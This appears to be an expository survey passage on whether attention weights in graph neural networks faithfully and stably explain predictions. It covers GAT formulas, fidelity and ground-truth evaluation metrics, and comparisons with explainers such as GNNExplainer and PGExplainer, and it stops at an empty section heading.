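# Attention weights as explanations in graph neural networks: faithfulness and stability

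## Graph attention and what it means for an explanation to be faithful

A graph neural network (GNN) takes as input a graph, which is a set of nodes and the edges that join pairs of them. A molecule, for example, is a graph whose nodes are atoms and whose edges are bonds. Some GNNs compute an attention weight for each edge, which sets how much of one node's information flows into the other. Researchers often treat these weights as an explanation of the network's output, assuming that the edges with the largest weights influenced it most. Such explanations are open to doubt because the weights may not reflect what the network used, and they may change when someone adds an edge or retrains the network.

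GNNs are mostly used for node classification or graph classification. In node classification, the network assigns a label to each node. The usual test case is Cora, a citation network that Veličković, Cucurull and colleagues (2017) used to test their attention model in *Graph Attention Networks*. Cora has 2,708 papers, 5,429 citation links and seven topics. The network is trained on the topics of only 140 papers and has to infer the rest from the words in each paper and the links. In graph classification, the network pools what it has computed for the separate nodes and gives the whole graph one label, such as whether a molecule is toxic.

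### Message passing and the GAT layer

Most GNNs work by message passing. Each node starts with a list of numbers, its representation, and in every layer it collects messages from its neighbours and updates that list. El, Choudhury and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Mechanistic Interpretability of Graph Transformers via Attention Graphs*, give the general form, which without edge features is

$$h_i^{\ell+1} = \phi\Big(h_i^{\ell},\ \bigoplus_{j \in \mathcal{N}_i} \psi(h_i^{\ell}, h_j^{\ell})\Big)$$

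Here $h_i^{\ell}$ is the representation of node $i$ at layer $\ell$, and $\mathcal{N}_i$ is the set of its neighbours. The function $\psi$ computes a message, $\bigoplus$ combines the messages with an order-independent operation such as a sum or mean, and $\phi$ produces the new representation.

Suppose paper A cites paper B, and B cites paper C. Each paper is a node with a single number, 0 for A, 3 for B and 9 for C, and each layer replaces a node's number with the mean of its own and its neighbours' numbers. After one layer, A has 1.5 and B has 4. After a second layer, A has the mean of those two, 2.75. No edge joins A to C, yet 1.5 of that 2.75, more than half, came from C through B. An explanation of which edges mattered for A has to account for that route.

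A plain average treats all neighbours alike. The graph attention network (GAT) of Veličković and colleagues learns how much each one should count. Its layer first multiplies every node's representation by the same learned matrix $W$. It then computes an attention score for node $i$ and each neighbour $j$:

$$e_{ij} = \text{LeakyReLU}\big(a^{\top}[W h_i \,\|\, W h_j]\big)$$

The bars mean that the layer joins the two transformed vectors end to end. It multiplies the result by a learned vector $a$, which gives one number, and passes that number through LeakyReLU, a function that leaves positive values alone and here shrinks negative ones to a fifth. Each node also counts as its own neighbour. Next a softmax turns the scores into attention weights:

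$$\alpha_{ij} = \frac{\exp(e_{ij})}{\sum_{k \in \mathcal{N}_i} \exp(e_{ik})}$$

The weights are positive, and those that one node gives out sum to 1. Scores of 2, 1 and 0, for example, become weights of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. A weight is therefore a share of one neighbourhood: a node with three neighbours has larger shares to give than a node with three hundred. Finally the layer takes the weighted sum of the transformed vectors and applies a nonlinear function $\sigma$:

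$$h_i' = \sigma\Big(\sum_{j \in \mathcal{N}_i} \alpha_{ij} W h_j\Big)$$

In practice a layer runs several copies of this computation in parallel. Each copy, called a head, has its own $W$ and $a$. The layer concatenates the heads' outputs, or averages them if it is the final layer. The Cora model has two layers: the first has eight heads that produce eight numbers each, and the second has one head that produces a score for each of the seven topics. Even this small model therefore gives every edge nine weights in each direction, and getting a single attention weight for an edge requires choosing how to combine them.

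### GATv2 and graph transformers

Brody, Alon and Yahav (2021), in *How Attentive are Graph Attention Networks?*, found a limit in the GAT score: within a head, every node ranks its potential neighbours in the same order. Their revision, GATv2, moves the nonlinearity inside:

$$e_{ij} = a^{\top}\,\text{LeakyReLU}\big(W[h_i \,\|\, h_j]\big)$$

GAT applies the matrix $W$ and the vector $a$ consecutively, so they collapse into a single linear step. GATv2 applies the LeakyReLU between them, which allows the ranking of neighbors to depend on which node is attending. The softmax and the weighted sum are unchanged.

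A graph transformer lets each node attend to every node in the graph, not just its neighbours. It makes three vectors from each node's representation: a query $Q$, a key $K$ and a value $V$. The score of a pair is the product $Q_i^{\top} K_j$, and the weighted sum runs over the values. This alone would ignore the edges, so designers add the graph's structure back in. El and colleagues describe a range of options. At one end, a mask sets the weight of every unconnected pair to zero, which gives a GAT-like model. In the middle, the model adds a bias to each score. Their version uses 1 divided by the length of the shortest path between the two nodes, which raises the scores of nearby nodes most. At the other end, attention is unrestricted. *An end-to-end attention-based approach for learning on graphs* (2024) describes another approach, which replaces the word positions of a language transformer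 with a graph equivalent such as Laplacian eigenvectors, numbers computed from the edges that indicate roughly where a node sits in the graph.

### Why people read the weights as reasons

When Veličković and colleagues introduced the graph attention network, they listed among its advantages that "analyzing the learned attentional weights may lead to benefits in interpretability", and pointed to machine translation, where researchers had already inspected attention in this way. They also drew the Cora network with edge thickness showing the summed attention weights. They wrote that interpreting the weights properly would require knowledge of the dataset, and left this for later work.

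Others have been less careful about treating attention weights as explanations. The weights are appealing because every prediction already produces them, one per edge and head and scaled to sum to 1, and because the model does multiply by them. Hu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Faithful Interpretation for Graph Neural Networks*, treat it as evident that the order of a node's weights reflects the importance of its neighbours. Shin, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Faithful and Accurate Self-Attention Attribution for Message Passing Neural Networks*, observe that studies of GNN explanation had long used attention as a baseline, mostly by averaging a GAT's weights over its layers. In the A–B–C example, that average would not take into account that the edges form a route from C to A.

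### Faithful, plausible, stable

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish two properties that many earlier papers conflated. Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects the reasoning behind the model's prediction, and plausibility is how convincing the explanation is to people. In their example, a judge sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with an explanation, and believes the explanation shows how the model reached the prediction. If the explanation is plausible but unfaithful, the judge is worse off than with no explanation. They add that people cannot check faithfulness by looking at the explanation, because anyone who already knew how the model reasoned would not need one.

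A third property, stability, is how little the explanation changes when the graph or the training run changes slightly. An explanation can have any one of the three properties without the other two. Suppose a GAT labels a paper "robotics". The paper cites three robotics papers, a statistics textbook and a biology article, but the model relies on the textbook because the papers that cited it in the training data happened to be about robotics.

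- A method that picks one of the three robotics papers at random is plausible. It is unfaithful, and its answer changes from run to run.
- A method that always picks the citation that comes first in the file, here the biology article, is perfectly stable. Nobody would find it convincing, and the model ignored that link.
- A method that picks the textbook is faithful, though a reader would think it odd. Train the model again from another random seed and it may latch onto some other accident of the data. The method's answer then has to change too, and an explanation that still named the textbook would be wrong.

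Stability is not good in itself, but Jacovi and Goldberg identify an assumption that ties it to faithfulness, namely that a model makes similar decisions on similar inputs if and only if its reasoning is similar. Under this assumption, an explanation that changes a lot while the input and output barely change must be unfaithful. They list the assumption as one that researchers use, without defending it, and it is easy to doubt for graphs. If either of two citations is enough to determine a label, adding an edge could shift the model's reliance from the first to the second without changing the label. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthy Graph Neural Networks* (2022) lists stability under added nodes or edges among the marks of a good explanation, with the caveat that a GNN's own prediction is sensitive to its input. Hu and colleagues go further and make stability a component of faithfulness.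 But in the example that opens their paper, the added edges and node change both the predicted class and the top-ranked neighbours, so a faithful explanation may have to change too.

Faithfulness is also a matter of degree. Jacovi and Goldberg expect that every method would fail on some counterexample if faithfulness had to be perfect, so they ask how faithful a method is for a given model, task or kind of input. They also argue that models said to be inherently interpretable, including those with attention, must pass the same tests as any other. Most of these tests are indirect because nobody can observe a model's reasoning. The deletion test, a common one, removes the parts of the input that an explanation ranks high or low and measures how the prediction changes. Different tests rest on different assumptions and can disagree, and *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied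 Explanations* (2026) still describes validating faithfulness as an open problem.

### Weight is not contribution

Even within one head of one layer, a large weight does not necessarily mean a large effect. The head multiplies each neighbour's transformed vector by its weight and adds up the results. Suppose a node has one neighbour with weight 0.7 whose transformed vector has length 0.1, and another with weight 0.3 whose vector has length 1. The first adds a vector of length 0.07 to the sum. The second adds one of length 0.3, which is over four times as long, even though its weight is less than half as large.

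Trained models can give large weights to short vectors, which then contribute little. In *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020) measured the weights and vector lengths in the language model BERT. Earlier researchers had been puzzled by the large weights BERT gives to a marker that only separates passages of text. Kobayashi and colleagues found that the vectors behind those weights were short, with a rank correlation of −0.69 between weight and length, so the marker contributed little. For ordinary words the correlation was close to zero (−0.06), which suggests that their weights are a noisy guide to contribution rather than an inverted one. A GAT uses the same matrix $W$ to compute both the score and the vector, but its formulas don't make a high score go with a long vector.

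The length-based figure of 0.3 describes what entered the sum better than 0.7 did, but it does not measure the effect on the prediction either. Two long vectors that point in opposite directions cancel, and a later layer may discard what remains.

### The output does not fix the weights

Suppose two neighbours send identical vectors $v$ and share all of the node's attention. Weights of 0.9 and 0.1 give $0.9v + 0.1v = v$, but any other split also gives $v$. The weights therefore cannot be worked out from the vectors and the output, and an explanation of why the first neighbour mattered nine times as much as the second would describe nothing that the output depends on.

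In *On Identifiability in Transformers*, Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019) proved that different weights can give the same output even when the vectors are not identical. If a head's vectors have $d$ entries, the weights must satisfy $d$ equations to reproduce the output and one more to sum to 1. With more than $d + 1$ nodes to attend to, there are more unknowns than equations, and infinitely many sets of weights give the same result. A softmax never outputs exactly zero, so the weights can shift slightly without any becoming negative. In the first layer of the Cora GAT, where $d$ is 8, this requires a neighbourhood of at least ten nodes. The average Cora paper has about four neighbours, so the proof applies mainly to heavily connected papers. In a graph transformer, it applies almost everywhere. El and colleagues ran models with 128 numbers per node on the same network, and with free attention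 each node attends to all 2,708 nodes.

How much this matters depends on what we require of an explanation. Many sets of weights may give the same output, but the model computes only one of them. In a GAT, the score depends on a neighbour only through $W h_j$, which is also the vector the neighbour sends, so two neighbours with identical vectors always get equal weights and the 0.9–0.1 split cannot arise. It can arise in a graph transformer, which computes keys and values separately, so two nodes can have the same value but different keys. *More Identifiable yet Equally Performant Transformers for Text Classification* (2021) defines identifiability so that alternative weights count only if the head's own score computation could produce them.

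Another response is to remove the part of the weights that has no effect on the output. Brunner and colleagues did this with what they called effective attention, but some of the resulting numbers can be negative. Naim and Asher (2024), in *On Explaining with Attention Matrices*, proposed a variant that keeps the sum at 1, and found that swapping one such set of weights for another changed a model's predictions. These weights can also be negative, although the paper claims they never are. For example, if three inputs send the numbers 0, 1 and 5 with weights 0.01, 0.01 and 0.98, the paper's projection gives weights of about −0.082, 0.125 and 0.957, which have the same sum and produce the same output. The result is unique, but a negative number is hard to interpret as a share of attention.

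### The dispute in language processing

Shin and colleagues remark that research on graphs had seen no debate about attention as deep as the one in language processing. That debate began with *Attention is not Explanation* (Jain and Wallace, 2019), which mostly studied recurrent networks. These read a text word by word and then attend over the results. Jain and Wallace first compared the attention weights with two other measures of a word's importance, the gradient (how sharply the output responds to a small change in the word) and the change in output when the word is left out. The rank correlation with gradients averaged 0.37 on film reviews and about 0.1 on one newsgroup task. They then shuffled the weights, which often hardly changed the prediction. They also searched for weights as different as possible from the originals that kept the prediction within 0.01, and usually found some.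 In one negative review, the original weights highlighted the word "waste", while the substitute weights highlighted "was". *Is Attention Interpretable?* (Serrano and Smith, 2019) altered weights in trained classifiers and concluded, more mildly, that attention is a noisy predictor of importance and not a fail-safe guide. The most useful result for graphs may be a side comparison by Jain and Wallace. When they replaced the recurrent network with a simple one that processes each word separately, the correlation on film reviews rose to about 0.65. They suspected that the recurrent network had lowered the correlation by mixing words together before attention is applied. A GAT's first layer attends over the nodes' own features, as in the simple network, while every later layer attends over mixtures of several nodes' features. One would therefore expect first-layer weights to be easier to trust.

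Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, objected that Jain and Wallace had detached the weights from the model that computes them and chosen substitutes separately for each text. That does not show that any trained model would produce such weights, and the existence of a second explanation does not make the first one false. They ran four tests of their own. In the first, they made all weights equal, which barely hurt performance on some tasks (on one news dataset the F1 score, a measure of accuracy, went from 0.964 to 0.960). They argued that attention explains nothing on those tasks because the model does not need it. In the second, they retrained from eight random seeds to see how much the weights vary without an adversary, and on one medical task they varied a lot. In the third, they imposed the trained weights on a simpler network and found that they helped,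 with a score of 0.753 on a diabetes task compared with 0.404 for equal weights. In the fourth, they trained whole models to match the original's predictions with different weights. This worked, though less dramatically than the text-by-text search, and the substitute weights mostly worked poorly in the simpler network. They concluded that attention can still serve as a plausible explanation, but that anyone who wants the one faithful explanation should be cautious. The first two tests carry over directly to graphs, and Veličković and colleagues had already run a version of the equal-weights test. On a dataset of protein interactions, their GAT scored 0.973 and the same network with constant attention scored 0.934, so the learned weights helped, but most of the performance did not depend on them.

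## How explanations of graph predictions are scored

Researchers test explanations of graph predictions mainly with deletion tests and ground-truth tests. A deletion test, which on graphs usually means removing edges, tests the model directly and works on any dataset. For a ground-truth test, researchers build artificial graphs whose labels follow a known rule and check whether the explanation includes the edges that the rule depends on. Because this test compares the explanation with the rule, it bears on faithfulness only if the model learned that rule.

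### The two fidelity scores

Most deletion tests report two numbers, known as fidelity scores. Let $p(G)$ be the probability that the model gives to its predicted class on the full graph $G$, and let $S$ be the explanation, a small subset of the edges. Then

$$\text{Fid}_+ = p(G) - p(G \setminus S), \qquad \text{Fid}_- = p(G) - p(S)$$

Fid+ is the drop in probability after deleting the explanation's edges, and a large drop suggests that the prediction needed them. Fid− is the drop after deleting everything else, and a small drop suggests that the explanation's edges were enough for the prediction.

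Suppose a model gives a molecule a probability of 0.90 of being mutagenic (able to cause genetic mutations), and the explanation consists of the two nitrogen–oxygen bonds of a nitro group. Without those bonds, the probability falls to 0.30, so Fid+ is 0.60. With only those bonds, the probability is 0.80, so Fid− is 0.10. *A Survey of Explainable Graph Neural Networks* (2022) also combines the two measures into a characterization score, the harmonic mean of Fid+ and 1 − Fid−, which is 0.72 in this example.

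Papers use the names Fid+ and Fid− differently. *QGShap* (2025) and *QGraphLIME* (2025) use Fid− for the test that removes the explanation and Fid+ for the one that keeps it. *Controllable GNN Explanations via Multi-Metric Preference Selection* (Verma, Deshmukh and Dasgupta, 2026) uses the usual names, Fid+ for removing the explanation and Fid− for keeping it, but subtracts the drop in the Fid− test from 1 so that larger is better for both scores.

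Both scores can mislead even when the model makes sensible predictions on the reduced graphs. If the molecule has two nitro groups and either is enough for the prediction, deleting one may lower the probability only to 0.88. Fid+ is then 0.02 for each group, though the model may have used both. The scores also depend on the size of the explanation. An explanation that lists every edge has a Fid− of zero and usually a large Fid+, but it doesn't show which edges mattered. Researchers therefore compare explanations of equal size.

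### Synthetic graphs with a known answer

The most common ground-truth test for node classification is BA-Shapes, described in *Explaining the Explainers in Graph Neural Networks* (2022). It attaches 80 copies of a five-node "house", a square with a roof, to a random graph of 300 nodes. The model classifies each node as outside the houses or as part of the top, middle or base of one. The correct explanation for a house node is the set of edges in its house. The usual score is the AUC, the chance that the explanation ranks a randomly chosen correct edge above a randomly chosen other edge, so guessing scores about 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1.

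In the Infection benchmark, some nodes of a random graph are infected, and each node's label is its distance from the nearest infected node. The correct explanation for a label is the path between those two nodes. Shin and colleagues used a version with 5,000 nodes. For a two-layer GAT, the labels have four classes: infected, one step away, two steps away, and further. They scored explanations only for nodes with a single correct path, which left 1,057 nodes for the two-layer model and 974 for a three-layer one.

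Faber, Moghaddam and Wattenhofer (2021) designed Infection in *When Comparing to Ground Truth is Wrong* because they distrusted the earlier tests. *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023) summarises their objections. A network may solve the task without using the labelled motif. For example, suppose each graph contains either a house or a five-node ring, and the label is which one it contains. A network can learn to detect only houses and answer "ring" by default, through a constant called a bias term. A faithful explanation of a "ring" prediction would then not highlight the ring, so it would get a poor AUC. A network may also need only part of a motif, or may have learned the task badly.

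The opposite error is a high score for a method that ignores the model. In BA-Shapes, the correct edges lie close to the target node, so a method can score well largely by picking nearby edges. *GraphFramEx* (2022) compared explainers across many datasets and found that personalized PageRank performed best on synthetic benchmarks. This method ranks nodes by how often a random walk from the target visits them, without using the model.

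Shortcuts are harder in Infection, because a model has to carry the signal along the path to get the distance right. Some ambiguity remains. A node gets the label "two steps away" partly because none of its direct neighbours is infected, and the path does not include the edges that show this. For nodes with no infection in reach, *Explaining the Explainers in Graph Neural Networks* counts all incoming paths of up to two steps as the correct explanation.

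### When deletion makes a graph unfamiliar

Deletion tests have a more basic problem, called the out-of-distribution problem. A model is reliable only on inputs that resemble its training data, and deletion produces graphs that do not. In MUTAG, a standard dataset of mutagenic molecules, the accepted explanation is a nitro group with two edges. *Towards Robust Fidelity for Evaluating Explainability of Graph Neural Networks* (Zheng, Shirani and colleagues, 2023) points out that the training data contains no graph made up of only two edges. If the model's prediction changes on that fragment, the reason may be the missing evidence or the unfamiliar input.

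In *GInX-Eval*, Amara, El-Assady and Ying (2023) showed that this happens in practice. They scored three artificial explainers on graph classification datasets: Truth, which returns the labelled edges, Inverse, which returns all the others, and Random. On a version of the keep-only test where 1 is best, Truth scored only about 0.5 on every labelled dataset but one. Inverse scored highest on a dataset of handwritten digits turned into graphs, and Random scored highest on the house-or-ring dataset. Some of these results could mean that the models did not use the labelled edges. But on a dataset of houses and grids, even removing edges outside the motifs first lowered accuracy, and it no longer did so after further training on the reduced graphs.

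That extra training is their remedy. For each explainer, they delete the 10%, 20% and so on of edges it ranks highest from all graphs, fine-tune the model on what is left, and measure how much accuracy it loses. On the house-and-grid data, Truth now caused a sharp loss after 10% of the edges were deleted, Random caused one after 20%, and Inverse caused none. When they tested real explainers on GIN (a GNN that sums its neighbours' messages without weighting them), five did no better than Random, including Integrated Gradients and PGExplainer. However, Random hurt accuracy about as much as Truth on all datasets except one, so failing to beat Random there is only weak evidence against an explainer.

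Fine-tuning also turns the test into a measure of how much information the deleted edges carried that the rest of the graph did not. The test then does not establish which edges the original model used, because in the molecule with two nitro groups, for example, a model that had relied on the first can learn to use the second and keep its accuracy.

Zheng and colleagues keep the model unchanged and delete fewer edges. Their robust Fid+ removes each edge of the explanation with a probability of 0.1. Their robust Fid− keeps the whole explanation and removes each other edge with a probability of 0.1. Each score is an average over 50 random draws. Most of the resulting graphs are similar to the original. With a two-edge explanation, about four in five Fid+ draws remove nothing, so the scores are small and useful mainly for ranking.

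They tested the idea on the labelled motifs in four datasets. They removed some of each motif's edges, added wrong ones, and checked whether the score fell as the explanation got further from the motif. A perfect metric would have a rank correlation of −1 with that distance. They used GIN and GCN networks. GCN weights neighbours by a fixed formula based on how many edges each node has.

| Dataset | GCN, Fid+ | GCN, robust Fid+ | GIN, Fid+ | GIN, robust Fid+ |
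|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tree-Cycles | 0.23 | −0.99 | 0.20 | −1.00 |
| Tree-Grid | 0.10 | −1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| BA-2Motifs | −0.92 | −1.00 | −0.84 | −1.00 |
| MUTAG | −0.19 | −1.00 | −1.00 | −1.00 |

Ordinary Fid+ pointed the wrong way in four of eight cases. Robust Fid+ did so in one, GIN on Tree-Grid, where Zheng and colleagues suspect that the model itself generalised poorly. The improvement is large, but it is measured against the labelled motif, so the experiment assumes that the models used that motif, an assumption that Faber and colleagues questioned.

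### Scores over many small changes

Agarwal, Zitnik and Lakkaraju (2021), in *Probing GNN Explainers*, defined faithfulness and stability without any labelled answer. For a node $u$, they make a set $K$ that holds the node and slightly altered copies of it, with small changes to its features or a few rewired edges. Unfaithfulness is the average distance between the model's output on each full neighbourhood $G_{u'}$ and its output after masking everything that the explanation $E_u$ leaves out:

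$$\frac{1}{|K|}\sum_{u' \in K} \big\lVert f(G_{u'}) - f(t(E_u, G_{u'})) \big\rVert_2$$

Here $f$ is the model and $t$ is the masking function. The definition repeats a keep-only test across nearby inputs, so an explanation cannot score well by luck on a single graph. The test still runs the model on masked graphs that may be unlike its training data. The mask also applies only to the node's own features and edges, so the definition does not cover edges further away.

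Instability is the distance between the explanation for $u$ and the explanation for an altered copy of $u$. The definition counts only small alterations that leave the prediction unchanged, so an explanation isn't penalised for changing when the prediction does. Agarwal and colleagues also proved upper limits on instability. For an explainer that uses the plain gradient, the limit grows with the size of the model's weights, so an unstable explanation may partly reflect an unstable model.

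On nine real datasets, gradient-based explainers did poorly on both faithfulness and stability. A baseline that picked edges at random matched the established explainers on faithfulness and sometimes beat them. The experiment does not show whether those explainers were poor or the faithfulness measure could not separate good edges from bad.

In *Faithful Explanations for Deep Graph Models*, Wang, Yao and colleagues (2022) treat an explanation as a prediction of how much the output will change when the graph changes slightly, and score it by the squared error of that prediction. Their own explainer had up to three orders of magnitude lower error than earlier ones, but they had built it to minimise this error.

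### Whether the metrics agree

Different scores can favour different explanations. In *Reconsidering Faithfulness in Regular, Self-Explainable, and Domain Invariant GNNs*, Azzolin, Longa and colleagues (2025) wrote the existing metrics in a common form, where each metric is defined by how it alters the graph and how it measures the change in output. They proved that, for some models and graphs, two such metrics can place the same explanation at opposite ends of the scale.

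Their test on three trained models, which first select a subgraph and then classify it, had less dramatic results. When they replaced the rest of the graph with parts of another graph and removed random edges, the model LECI scored 81 and the model GSAT scored 78. When they only deleted a fixed number of edges from the rest, GSAT scored 84 and LECI scored 82. The scores varied by one to three points between runs, so the change of order could be noise.

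Neither Fid+ nor robust Fid+ penalizes an explanation for including irrelevant edges. Suppose only one edge in an explanation matters. Fid+ deletes every edge in the explanation, so the irrelevant ones make no difference. Robust Fid+ deletes the important edge with a probability of 0.1, however many irrelevant ones surround it. Azzolin and colleagues instead delete a fixed number of edges. If they delete one, they remove the important edge half the time from a two-edge explanation and a tenth of the time from a ten-edge one. When they enlarged GSAT's explanations from the top 30% of edges to the top 90%, robust Fid+ rose from 18 to 21, while their score fell from 54 to 34. Zheng and colleagues could not have detected this weakness from the correlations they reported, because they held the share of added wrong edges fixed each time.

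Deleting an edge is ambiguous when a model uses attention. Take the node from the earlier softmax example, whose three neighbours have weights of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. If a tester deletes the first edge from the graph, the softmax runs again and the other two weights rise to 0.73 and 0.27. If the tester only sets the first neighbour's message to zero, they stay at 0.24 and 0.09. The first test therefore measures the combined effect of losing one message and tripling the weights of the other two.

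Di Mauro, Grassia and Mangioni (2026), in *What Does It Mean to Remove an Edge?*, measured how much this matters. They used Integrated Gradients, which adds up the gradient of the output as edges go from zero to full strength, to build two rankings of the edges in each graph, one suited to deletion and one to silencing. They then scored both rankings under both tests, removing up to half the edges. The experiment covered nine graph classification datasets and used GIN, GCN and GATv2 models with two to five layers and ten random seeds per depth.

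For GIN, which has no weights to recompute, the two tests should agree exactly, and they did to within 0.00001. In 10 of the 11 usable combinations of a dataset with GCN or GATv2, the gap between the rankings depended on the test. In nine, each ranking scored better than the other on the test it was built for. Using a margin between classes instead of the raw class score reduced that count to eight. Only three of the combinations used GATv2, all with molecules, so the evidence about attention is limited.

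Di Mauro and colleagues do not call either test correct. Deletion suits questions such as what the model would predict if one paper had not cited another. Silencing is closer to what an attention weight describes, because the weight is a share computed with all neighbours present.

### What a good score supports

A large Fid+ shows that removing a set of edges together, using one particular method, changes one particular model's output a lot, but not that each edge in the set mattered. A small Fid− shows that the edges can reproduce the output, though the model may have relied on others. *QGShap* notes that fidelity can stay high when an explainer ranks the wrong nodes first, and *GNN Explanations that do not Explain and How to find Them* (2026) reports that most faithfulness metrics can fail to detect explanations unrelated to how the model reaches its labels.

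A fidelity score also means little without a baseline, and the most informative baseline is the score for an equal number of random edges in the same model. *AIMing for Standardised Explainability Evaluation in GNNs* (2026) warns against comparing fidelity scores across models, whose decision boundaries and output scales differ. If attention in a GATv2 has a higher Fid+ than attention in a GAT, the GATv2 may just be more sensitive to missing edges.

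A high AUC shows that an explanation matches the rule behind the data. *Why Self-Inconsistency Arises in GNN Explanations and How to Exploit It* (2026) prefers AUC to fidelity, but it uses datasets where earlier work had checked that the labelled edges agree with how such models make predictions. Without that check, a high AUC is evidence of plausibility, and a low one could mean that the explainer is bad or that the model solves the task another way. A low instability score by itself is even weaker evidence, because the method that always picked the first citation in the file would also have a very low score.

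## Early tests that read the weights directly

The first researchers to test attention as an explanation of graph predictions had to reduce many weights to one number per edge, and they did it by averaging. Ying, Bourgeois and colleagues (2019), in *GNNExplainer*, took the mean of an edge's attention weight across all layers. A neighbour one step away may also be two steps away by another route, they noted, so it was not obvious which layer's weight to use. For a model with several heads, a layer-wise average is

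$$\bar\alpha_{ij} = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{\ell=1}^{L}\frac{1}{H_\ell}\sum_{h=1}^{H_\ell}\alpha_{ij}^{(\ell,h)}$$

where $L$ is the number of layers and $H_\ell$ is the number of heads in layer $\ell$.

This recipe requires choosing whether to average within each layer first or to count every head equally. Suppose an edge in the Cora GAT has a weight of 0.1 in all eight first-layer heads and 0.7 in the second layer's single head. Averaging by layer gives 0.4, while averaging all nine weights equally gives 0.17. Averaging can also hide how strongly each head distinguishes between neighbours. If one head gives two neighbours weights of 0.9 and 0.1 and another gives them 0.1 and 0.9, both neighbours end up with 0.5.

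Ying and colleagues also objected that their own baseline gives an edge the same number whichever node's prediction is being explained. If paper B cites paper C, the weight that B gives to C is the same whether the prediction is for B, for a paper that cites B, or for a paper elsewhere in the network. Yet an edge can be essential to one prediction and irrelevant to another. This objection applies more to averaging the weights than to attention itself, because Shin and colleagues later got much better explanations from GAT weights by following the routes to the target node.

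### Attention as the baseline for GNNExplainer and PGExplainer

GNNExplainer is a post-hoc explainer, a separate method applied to a trained model. For each prediction, it learns a mask that assigns every edge a number between 0 and 1. It adjusts the mask to keep the predicted class likely while penalising masks that retain a lot of the graph. PGExplainer trains a small network on many predictions at once, and that network can then score the edges behind a new prediction without further training.

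The papers that introduced the two methods compared them with averaged attention and with a gradient method. Most of the datasets are artificial. BA-Community joins two BA-Shapes graphs and gives the nodes features that reflect which of the two they belong to. Tree-Cycles and Tree-Grid attach six-node rings or three-by-three grids to a binary tree, and BA-2Motifs asks whether a graph contains a house or a ring. *Towards Inductive and Efficient Explanations for Graph Neural Networks*, a later account of PGExplainer, gives these AUC scores:

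| Dataset | Attention | Gradient | GNNExplainer | PGExplainer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BA-Shapes | 0.815 | 0.882 | 0.925 | 0.963 |
| BA-Community | 0.739 | 0.750 | 0.836 | 0.945 |
| Tree-Cycles | 0.824 | 0.905 | 0.948 | 0.987 |
| Tree-Grid | 0.612 | 0.667 | 0.875 | 0.907 |
| BA-2Motifs | 0.674 | 0.717 | 0.742 | 0.926 |
| MUTAG | 0.765 | 0.783 | 0.727 | 0.873 |

Attention scored lowest on every artificial dataset. Its largest gap to GNNExplainer was on Tree-Grid, where GNNExplainer scored 43% higher. On MUTAG, the only dataset of real molecules, attention scored higher than GNNExplainer.

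These scores all measure plausibility, because they compare the explanation with the labelled motif. Himmelhuber et al. (2021) found that the "house" motif did not consistently make a GNN's prediction more certain than trivial alternatives did, such as the target node alone.

The comparison also changes the model along with the explanation method. Attention weights exist only in an attention model, so the researchers trained a separate GAT for that row of the experiment, while the other methods explained a different network. When the PGExplainer researchers switched the explained model to a GCN, GNNExplainer's AUC fell from 0.925 to 0.742 on BA-Shapes and from 0.948 to 0.540 on Tree-Cycles, both below attention's earlier scores. The GCN classified the BA-Shapes test nodes perfectly, so poor training does not explain the drop on that dataset. Both drops are larger than most of the differences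 between attention and GNNExplainer in the table.

A more specific reason to distrust the attention scores on BA-Shapes, Tree-Cycles, Tree-Grid and BA-2Motifs is that these datasets have no node features. Researchers usually give every node the same vector instead. A GAT that follows the formulas of Veličković and colleagues then computes the same score for every neighbour, so each weight is 1 divided by the size of the neighbourhood. Because the weights sum to 1, the weighted average is the same vector for every node, in this layer and each later one, and the network cannot tell any two nodes apart. Such weights could still score well above 0.5 on BA-Shapes, because nodes in a house have few neighbours and so give each one a larger weight than the well-connected nodes of the random graph do. Unless the GAT had some extra input, such as each node's number of edges, 0.815 is weak evidence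 that its attention weights identified the houses.

The later PGExplainer paper does include a deletion test, which removes edges in order of their scores and tracks the model's accuracy. It reports results for PGExplainer and GNNExplainer on two datasets, but not for attention.

In the paper's one scientific application, the researchers again checked explanations against a known answer. They trained a GNN on brain scans of 460 people, with each brain as a graph of 76 regions, to predict which of two groups a person belonged to. The groups came from a statistical analysis that links brain scans to behavioural measures such as sleep quality. PGExplainer's scores for the regions had a rank correlation of 0.33 with the pattern the analysis had found. The agreement is modest, and some of it was to be expected because the same analysis had supplied the labels. It makes the explanation more plausible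 to a neuroscientist but does not test whether the GNN relied on those regions. A study that used attention weights in the same way would also need to test that separately.

### A broader comparison on molecules

Sanchez-Lengeling, Wei and colleagues tested attention alongside gradient-based and related methods on four GNN architectures, including a GAT, in *Evaluating Attribution for Graph Neural Networks* (2020). In most of their tasks, the model has to detect whether a molecule contains a particular group of atoms or combination of groups, such as a fluoride and a carbonyl. The rule used to label the molecules also identifies the correct atoms. To score atoms rather than bonds, the researchers averaged the GAT's attention weights for each edge and split the result equally between the two atoms it joins.

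They judged the methods on four properties. Accuracy is how well an explanation matches the correct atoms, mostly measured by AUC. Consistency is how little this accuracy varies among the best-performing tenth of 195 model configurations. Stability is how little it changes after small alterations to a molecule that affect neither the prediction nor the correct atoms. To test what they called faithfulness, they damaged the training data and checked whether the explanations got worse along with the model.

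One experiment shuffled the labels of a growing share of the training set, from none to all of it. The other trained models to detect a group P while making P appear more and more often with a second group, Q. The models gradually came to respond to the combination, so a faithful method should then have highlighted both groups.

They concluded that attention "performed poorly" overall and recommended CAM, which multiplies the activations of the last layer by the weights that lead to the output. They noted that they had tried only one way of converting attention into an explanation. Most other methods also did worse on GATs than on other architectures, so the GATs themselves may partly explain attention's poor result. The GATs may have solved the tasks in a way that matched the labelled atoms less well, or in a way that is harder for any method to recover.

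The accuracy and consistency results again concern plausibility. The stability results do too, since an explanation that moves from one wrong atom to another can keep the same AUC and count as stable. The shuffled-label experiment does test something about the model, because a method that always highlighted the same atoms would fail it, but it does not show which atoms affected a particular prediction. The experiment with P and Q comes closer to testing faithfulness, because the correct explanation depends on what the model has learned. None of these comparisons reported a deletion test for attention, so they do not show whether the edges with large averaged weights affected the GATs' predictions.

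### When attention learns to pick out the right nodes

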